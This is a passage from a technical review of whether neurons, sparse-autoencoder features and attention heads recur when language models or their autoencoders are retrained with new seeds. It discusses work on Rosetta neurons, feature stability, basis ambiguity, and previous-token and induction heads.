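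Newer evidence on size does not use the rotated baseline. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They count two neurons as a match, which they call Rosetta neurons, if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The number of matches follows

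$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the number of neurons in each model and $\alpha$ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. With fifty times as many neurons, a pair of models would have 7 to 15 times as many matches, but the matched share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its earlier value. The trend disappeared in untrained networks and when Dravid and colleagues scrambled which inputs corresponded.

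The rotated baseline therefore doesn't fully explain the falling share, and the number of recurring neurons could still be growing. But these matches don't require a minimum correlation, so a Rosetta neuron may not be universal by the earlier test. The models also differ in much more than their seed.

Dravid and colleagues explain the curve with a model in which features compete for neurons. The importance of the $r$-th feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Making a feature dominate one neuron has diminishing returns, and the total budget for doing so grows in proportion to the number of neurons $N$. The best allocation then isolates a number of features proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest mixed in combinations that can vary between training runs. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.4 to 2.

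The same model predicts that matched neurons become more selective as language models grow, and measurements are consistent with this. In one hand-picked case, Dravid and colleagues used a single Pythia-6.9B neuron that had a counterpart in OPT to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.09 for a neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart.

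### Heads and neurons in the same analysis

None of these studies compares neurons with a larger unit. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict missing amino acids much as BERT predicts missing words. The models had to fill in an amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, with small differences between the copies.

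Pomerants and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to score every attention head and MLP, and kept the highest-scoring ones until the circuit reached 85% faithfulness. They then scored the neurons inside the circuit's MLPs and kept the same percentage in each layer, aiming for about 80% faithfulness. They repeated the analysis with five seeds and called a unit consistent if at least four runs selected it.

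Their seeds are sampling seeds, which draw new protein sequences for the same trained model, so the results do not show whether the same units would recur after retraining. The table gives the consistent units as a fraction of all units selected in at least one run. The last column gives the fraction expected if each run had picked the same number of units at random.

| Unit | ESM-3 | ESM-C | Random selection |
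|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) | Below 0.1% |
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) | Below 1% |
| Whole MLPs | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 97–98% |

MLPs, the coarsest unit, have the highest score, but it is the weakest evidence of recurrence because almost every MLP is in the circuit and random choices would agree just as well. Heads and neurons both recur far more often than expected by chance, and the small number of heads does not explain the large gap between heads and neurons.

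Pomerants and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the noisier neuron results. One is that the method selects a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer. In a layer with few important neurons, it also selects unimportant ones, and small changes in the scores can decide which. Heads were selected without this quota, so the comparison between heads and neurons also involves a change in selection rule. The other reason is that some neurons may matter only for particular proteins, so a new sample brings in new neurons. The study does not separate these explanations, so it leaves open whether the noise comes from the method or the model. Consistent neurons coincided with the highest-scoring ones in 84% of cases in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C, which suggests that much of the instability is among lower-scoring neurons.

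Changing the selection method can also change which neurons a study reports. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared methods of choosing neurons to switch off in two text models with about 8 billion parameters. When each method selected 30% of the neurons, the methods that trace a neuron's contribution to the output had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 to 0.68 with one another, against about 0.18 by chance. Simpler rankings, based on the size of weights and activations, agreed less on MLP neurons, with an index of 0.44 in one model and 0.37 in the other.

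One small step in the calculation can change which neurons a method selects. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scores each neuron at every token and keeps the maximum. With the mean instead, the method selected neurons whose removal barely changed the benchmark results.

### Roles recur more often than individuals

Some claims about neurons can replicate without a match for each individual neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons affect the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower them. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after the middle layers, until the very last layers, where suppression neurons become much more numerous. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely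 the same pattern. The pattern holds in GPT-2 medium even though about 99% of its individual neurons fail the test for universality.

The evidence that rarer roles recur is weaker. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one GPT-2 medium model has little effect on which token ranks highest, but activating it more strongly usually makes the model's predictions less certain. GPT-2 small has a neuron with a similar effect. One example in each of two models shows that the role can recur, but not how often it does.

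The families of neurons found in a model can also depend on its training data. ESM-3 and ESM-C both have neurons for single amino acids, for groups of chemically similar ones and for repeated segments. When identifying repeats, only ESM-3 uses neurons that respond to the protein's local folded shape. Pomerants and colleagues relate this difference to training, which included protein structures for ESM-3 but only sequences for ESM-C.

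A retrained GPT-2 should therefore also have some late neurons that suppress groups of related tokens, but we usually can't expect a particular neuron to reappear, even at a different index. The neurons that do recur tend to have large weights, activate rarely, and respond to something specific, but confirming that any one of them recurs requires checking a second trained model.

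## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders recur?

When researchers train a second sparse autoencoder on the same language model, between about 30% and over 90% of features reappear, depending largely on the autoencoder's size and design. That is far more than the 1% to 5% of neurons that recur, but this test is easier because the language model stays fixed and only the autoencoder's random seed changes, so any difference between the two autoencoders comes from the tool.

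### Training a sparse autoencoder

A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activation vector $h$ at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 7, for every token. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each vector in two steps, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

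The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ with one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, which some designs omit, is a penalty for using too many features.

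The designs differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative entries to zero and adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining entries. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

This objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and does not depend on how later layers use the activations. It also has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to these optima, though they had expected different optima to share more features.

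### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose found that even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would lack a match after eight comparisons, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Some features must be much more likely to recur than others. The most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least active had none, although the relationship was uneven in between.

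The overlap also depended on the settings, falling with a larger dictionary or higher $k$ and rising with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. These differences help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders, reported that over 90% of features were shared. The drop from 42% to 30% between Pythia and Llama is harder to interpret, because both the model and the dictionary size changed.

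Features that do not recur can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each feature and then use the explanation to predict which passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second run responded to short pieces of longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose selected this example for its high score and low similarity, and features found in more runs scored better on average. But the example shows that a single run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful.

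However, a good explanation is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. Heap and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high scores of this kind do not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered anything the model learned. Some well-explained features that appear in only one run may be real features that the other runs missed, and others may just be easy to describe.

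### A probability for each feature

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs. All had 16,384 features and $k = 64$, and all were trained on the same billion activations, in the same order, from the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. For each feature in one run, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

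The average reappearance probability was 0.75, so two runs would be expected to share 75% of their features. The comparable figure for Pythia-160M was 42%. Several differences could explain the gap. The GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size, and a match required only similar decoder vectors, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree. The models and the type of activation also differed.

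Gerasimov and colleagues call about 52% of features stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of runs. Another 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must have had an average probability of returning of roughly 0.6 to give an overall mean of 0.75, so the features divide only approximately into two groups.

Unstable features respond mainly to spelling. A typical automatic explanation was 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words' for an unstable feature and 'the phrase "so as to"' for a stable one. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of explanations of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

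Gerasimov and colleagues then removed stable and unstable features from the reconstruction in separate tests to see how much each group contributed. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. A typical unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens and a typical stable one on 0.44%, so four unstable features are together active more often than one stable feature. Yet removing the unstable features made little difference to the quality of the reconstruction, and did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. Removing the stable features did much more damage. Part of the gap may be because some stable features reach much higher activation values, much as universal neurons tend to have larger weights.

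As a control, the researchers repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received high explanation scores. The high recurrence in the trained model therefore depends on its learned weights, not just on the autoencoder, the transformer architecture and the text.

### When the subspace returns and the features do not

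A feature found by one sparse autoencoder can be missing from a second because the second doesn't represent that part of the activation space, or because it represents the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues call the latter basis ambiguity.

A two-dimensional example shows how it arises. Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and one autoencoder learns three features there, spaced 120 degrees apart:

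$$A_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad A_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad A_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A second autoencoder learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees:

$$B_1 = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad B_2 = (-1,\ 0), \quad B_3 = (0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Either set can produce any point in the plane using at most two features with positive coefficients. For example, the point $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ is both $2A_1 + A_2$ and $2B_1 + B_3$. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, both sets do equally well on the training objective. Yet the highest cosine between any $A$ and any $B$ is 0.5, so no feature recurs at a cut-off of 0.7.

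The ambiguity disappears if the activations are concentrated along particular directions. If they all lay along $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$, the first dictionary would need one active feature for each activation and the second would need two, so training for sparsity would favour the first.

To see whether something similar happens in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions the group occupies. They computed it from the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how strongly the features spread along each of their main directions:

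$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A set of features spread equally along $r$ directions has an effective rank of $r$. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80% to 81% for stable features.

The researchers next took the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$ and asked how much of the unstable features in run $s$ lay within them:

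$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the unstable features of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the directions from run $a$. These directions captured the other run's features nearly as well as that run's own main directions did.

A subspace is a coarser unit than a feature, so more agreement is expected by chance. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions would capture $r/768$ of the features on average, which is 13% for 100 dimensions and 65% for 500. The unstable features have an effective rank of about 450 to 500, so agreement over all of those dimensions would be weak evidence. The comparison is more informative at small $r$.

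A second test is less open to this objection. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was about 0.7 on both runs, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score around 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a similar, recognisable region of the activation space across runs.

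Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to confirm that basis ambiguity can produce this pattern. They built 32-dimensional activations, each combining eight of 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the autoencoders recovered their shared plane better than chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

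### Larger dictionaries and more data

Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a different reading. Their match rates between runs also fall with dictionary size, but the number of matched features implied by those rates keeps growing:

| Dictionary size | Active features ($k$) | Share matched | Approximate number matched |
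|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,900 |

As models got larger, the number of matched neurons also grew while their share shrank. The table is limited evidence about language models' internal workings for two reasons. The activations came from gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns an entire text into a single vector, so they are not from a residual stream. The largest dictionary also had twice as many active features, which would probably reduce the overlap by itself.

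Peng and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that a dictionary of size $m$ with a near-optimal loss then recovers every sufficiently common atom, if its sparsity matches the data. An atom counts as common enough if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is active, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. Small dictionaries should therefore contain the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

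In line with this, 72.6% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. The guarantee is weak, because if $p_i$ falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms covered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. Simulated autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

The claim that larger dictionaries are less stable replicates only in some layers and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features on three models. As the dictionary grew, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

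More training data helps, up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied much smaller amounts, comparing autoencoders with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the share of features that passed the same strict test as in the Pythia study rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have settled. These shares may overstate how well the smaller runs' features recur. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests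 that the runs had the same starting weights.

### What a match establishes

Matched features may not mean the same thing. In the same study, the best match in the reference for a medical-terms feature from the 5-million-token run responded to mathematical expressions and code. That pair had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. A pair with a similarity above 0.8 had nearly identical explanations, both describing comparative adjectives and adverbs.

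Two features with a high cosine may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this in DINOv2, a vision model, by ablating matched features and comparing the effects on the output. The share of pairs whose effects were similar enough to pass rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends that researchers report this share alongside the number of pairs with a high cosine. Matched features may also have different effects in steering, in which a researcher strengthens a feature to change what the model does.

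Retraining the language model is a much harder test. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, took nine versions of Pythia-70M with different training seeds, applied autoencoders trained on one version directly to another, and called the transfer "catastrophic". The post attributes the failure to the rotation of the residual stream between versions and says the features themselves are the same.

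### Attempts to make features more repeatable

The simplest remedy is to use a different type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
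| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At roughly equal sparsity, the more stable designs reconstruct their inputs less accurately. The ReLU autoencoder can make up for this by being less sparse. With 91 active features, it explained about as much variance as a TopK autoencoder with 32, and it was still more stable (76% against 62%).

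Other remedies restrict the dictionary directly. Archetypal autoencoders tie each feature to representative points in the training data, which limits how much the seed can change the features. The method comes from work on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text activations. HierarchicalTopK, in the table above, trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Ordered dictionaries are related. They require the first few features to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, and require the same as each further feature is added. This gives the features a fixed rank, whereas their order in an ordinary dictionary is arbitrary.

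Pooling, by contrast, leaves the training objective unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. On standard benchmarks, it scored slightly higher for explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and for detecting a concept with one feature (0.673 against 0.656), but lower on two tests of targeted ablation.

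The main drawback is having to train several autoencoders to obtain one, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features. The extra training also made some of the selected features less typical of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

### Is a more repeatable dictionary a truer one?

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement for sparse autoencoders. If features change with the seed, researchers have to interpret them again after every run, and other groups cannot check explanations or circuits built from them. The paper also disputes the idea that inconsistency is unavoidable, and reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations.

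That figure is the average cosine over the best one-to-one matching, not the share of features that recur. An average of 0.80 could arise, for example, if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the other 30% had 0.40, so a substantial minority of features may have no real counterpart.

Song and colleagues use a theorem and a simulation to argue that consistency between runs indicates that an autoencoder has found the true features. Under the theorem, if the data are exact sums of $k$ features from a well-behaved dictionary, and the examples are varied enough, then any two dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly with $k$ active features are identical apart from order and scale. The simulated data came from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK autoencoder of the right size and sparsity recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared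 with 0.63 for a ReLU autoencoder. Agreement between runs rose as the learned features came closer to the true ones.

These conditions are unlikely to hold for a language model. Nobody knows how many features a model has or how many are active at once, and real autoencoders leave some error. TopK was the better design on the artificial data, but the ReLU autoencoder is more repeatable on GPT-2. The simulation doesn't support inferring from this repeatability that ReLU dictionaries represent GPT-2's features more accurately.

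Results can also easily be repeatable without being informative. The team that made Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders started from the same random seed. Using the same seed can make dictionaries look alike without making any of them more accurate.

A method can be almost perfectly repeatable under one kind of change and replicate poorly under another. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs. But when Peng and colleagues changed the data, at most 15% of the directions it found recurred between datasets, with a median of 1%, compared with 26% to 59% of autoencoder features.

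Real features can also fail to recur. The 20 features that shared a plane in the artificial dataset were real by construction, but autoencoders rarely found the same versions of them twice. A claim about the plane would have replicated, but a claim about any one learned direction usually would not have.

This reflects a disagreement about whether there is a single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, but not necessarily the only one. Peng and colleagues think their results favour a fixed set of atoms, which larger autoencoders would gradually uncover. Changing only the seed cannot settle the matter, because a shared bias in the training method would also make features recur. Features that recur across different designs and datasets are better evidence. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to look for findings that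 hold across several types of autoencoder and to check by ablation that the features affect the model's behaviour.

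## Do attention heads take the same roles in retrained models?

A few types of attention head reappear in every retrained model that researchers have checked, though at a different index and sometimes in a different layer. Many other heads, especially in the middle layers, match only loosely across models. Much of the evidence comes from comparing where heads attend, not what they output.

### Matching heads across 1,210 models

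Bali and colleagues repeatedly trained 26 kinds of model. Twenty-four are small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. They come with or without MLPs and use one of two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates). The researchers trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two kinds are GPT-2 small with each optimiser, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

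A head's best-match score compares its attention weights with those of heads in the same layer of one retrained model. Bali and colleagues compute it on 100 prompts and average it over all the retrained models to get the head's stability:

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} s_i^{(m,n)}$$

Here $s_i^{(m,n)}$ is the best match that head $i$ of model $m$ has in model $n$, and $N$ is the number of models.

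In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, mean stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. Stability measures how closely a head is matched in the retrained models, on average, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the fifth layer's heads recur. A head could score 0.70 because only some training runs produce its role, giving it a near-perfect match (0.95) in half the retrained models and a poor one (0.45) in the rest. It could also score 0.70 by having a mediocre match in every model, in which case it may have no real counterpart in any of them.

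The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in the 8- and 12-layer models than in shallower ones. In these deeper models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap was also slightly wider with 8 heads per layer than with 16. That difference may come from the scoring, since a head in a 16-head layer has twice as many candidates for its best match.

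Some heads may seem unstable only because their counterparts are in another layer. To check this, Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the retrained model. The best match was usually in the same layer, but for middle-layer heads it was often in a neighbouring one. The wider search raised measured stability only slightly, so differences in layer explain little of the dip.

They also measured how far apart each head's outputs were on different prompts, and mapped the heads in two dimensions, placing those with similar distances close together. Heads from different architectures and training runs grouped by relative depth. Depth therefore helps predict a head's behaviour, but heads at the same depth can share broad properties even if no individual role recurs across models.

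### Prompt length, weight size and the optimiser

Stability dropped on longer prompts, most clearly in the middle layers. Two heads that attend identically get a score of 1 at any prompt length, so longer prompts lower the score only for heads without an exact counterpart. Stability figures from different studies are comparable only if the prompts have similar lengths.

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the correlation between a layer's stability and the average size of its query weights was negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. This correlation is uninformative for the two-layer models, because a correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1.

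This led Bali and colleagues to compare the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so limits how large the weights become. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but only a little in the shallower models with MLPs. The models predicted text about as well as with Adam, and the least stable layer stayed in about the same position.

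If the gain is real, labs could make heads more repeatable with almost no extra effort. But smaller query weights also tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns have a high cosine similarity whatever the heads contribute to the output. Researchers could check whether AdamW also makes the heads within one model look more alike. If it does, part of the gain comes from heads becoming less distinctive.

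### Do the unstable heads matter?

Instability is less of a concern in heads that have little effect on a model's predictions. To measure each head's effect, Bali and colleagues set its output to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative with depth, which suggests that unstable heads matter more in later layers. Bali and colleagues present this as a general result in the abstract but limit it to "some deeper layers" in their summary for non-specialists.

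The cautious version is easier to defend. In a layer of eight heads, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test. Redundancy could also produce the pattern without unstable heads having more important roles. If a layer contains several similar heads, each is likely to have a good match in a retrained model, and the others can compensate when researchers remove it. A distinctive head is less likely to have a match and has no similar heads to compensate for it, so it would look both less stable and more important. Backup heads that compensate in this way masked the effect of ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small.

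Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, with either optimiser. They suggest that the shared stream pushes separately trained models towards similar representations, which would explain why models with different heads make similar predictions. However, the size of the gap has no clear meaning, because they scored the stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine similarity.

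The two objects also differ in a way that favours the stream. If a retrained model had completely different heads in layer 5, much of the stream after layer 5 would still come from the input tokens and earlier layers. A fairer test would compare only what each layer's heads add to the stream, using CKA for both.

### Previous-token heads appear on schedule

A different approach is to define a role in advance and look for it in every model. Trott chose one of the simplest, attending to the token immediately before the current one. If $A_h(i, j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens, the head's score is

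$$R_h = \frac{A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + \dots + A_h(n, n-1)}{n-1}$$

which is the average share of attention that goes to the previous token. Trott computed it on ten English stories for nine training seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. At each point, the highest score of any head represented the model.

The timing was very consistent across models. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in this highest score ($R^2 = 0.95$). Previous-token attention began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The result was similar for every story.

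Part of this agreement arises because the curves all start low, rise once and level off, and any two curves like that correlate strongly. The narrow window is better evidence of agreement, since step 2,000 is only 1.4% of the way through training. But few of the 16 checkpoints fall near the window, so Trott could not have detected small differences in timing between seeds.

Larger models started earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. This may be partly because they have more heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384. The maximum of 384 scores will usually be higher than the maximum of 24, even if typical heads in the two models behave alike.

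The location of these heads was less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, Trott found little consistency in position, with some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Averaged over all heads, previous-token attention fell with depth (coefficient −0.11, standard error 0.005). This linear trend describes the typical head, so the strongest heads could still be in the middle layers.

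The results on position also depend on the measure. Trott repeated the analysis with a second measure, a head's attention to the previous token divided by its attention to the current one. The results on timing stayed the same, but those on position changed, even though the two measures correlate at 0.68 or more within every model. Researchers studying the same models could therefore reach different conclusions about where these heads are if they used different measures.

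Trott found that every seed developed, at about the same point in training, a head that attends to the previous token. Because Trott measured only attention, the experiment does not show whether these heads use that token's information in the same way or affect predictions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, report similar timing for heads that may have a more complex role, helping to resolve ambiguous words. These heads developed at similar points in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

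### Induction heads

The induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, is the best example of a type of head that recurs. Suppose a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes that token more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the role by these two properties and tests for them on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out memorised common phrases as an explanation.

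The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head writes the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream. At the second "Mrs", the induction head can then attend to a position whose preceding token was "Mrs", which is the position of "Dursley". Without this record, it could attend to the earlier "Mrs" but not to the token after it.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of different sizes and designs. Those with more than one layer developed induction heads abruptly, in most cases after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while ordinary one-layer models never did. The models also became worse at some predictions. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, they began to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs", which made them wrong at the first "Mrs Potter".

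To test whether the missing partner was the obstacle, Olsson and colleagues changed what each head compares its queries with. They replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the previous one,

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. Each key can then carry information about the preceding token without a separate head. With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and two-layer models improved sooner. The result supports the claim that induction depends on a source of previous-token information, which in an ordinary transformer is another head.

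Induction heads also return after retraining. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a small model retrained with three new seeds. Every version had at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, but the exact number did not replicate. Some versions had one of each, while another had two of each.

Retraining can also change which layers the heads occupy. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a model with three layers and one head per layer to continue repeated pairs. The previous-token head and the induction head can occupy layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three arrangements solve the task, and the starting weights determined which one developed. The claim that a previous-token head feeds an induction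 head in a later layer holds in all three, but the claim that the induction head is in layer 3 holds in only two.

The winning arrangement was hard to predict. The layer 2 and 3 arrangement tended to win when its own components started out strong, but the layer 1 and 2 arrangement won only when a component of the layer 2 and 3 arrangement also started out strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that this component holds back the layer 1 and 3 arrangement, which would otherwise win. This is a toy model without MLPs, but it shows how retraining can move a head to another layer without changing its role or its partner's.

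The timing of induction heads, by contrast, is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens at which they form follows

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each training batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction. When Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with two more seeds, the timing barely changed.

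Training data can still prevent induction heads from developing. In the same experiments, models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, probably because such short texts contain too few repeated pairs. Induction heads therefore recur across seeds and sizes when copying helps predict the training text, as it does in almost all ordinary language-model training.

Trott suggests that they recur so reliably because their function is simple, concerns tokens directly and helps with the training objective. Roles that researchers define through a human task may recur less reliably. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, studied retrieval heads, which fetch facts from long documents, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within a model, ablating the heads most important for one of eight tasks on company filings usually hurt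 performance on the other tasks too. But ablating the heads selected for a given task did not consistently hurt performance across models. These models differ in much more than their seed, so this does not directly test retraining.

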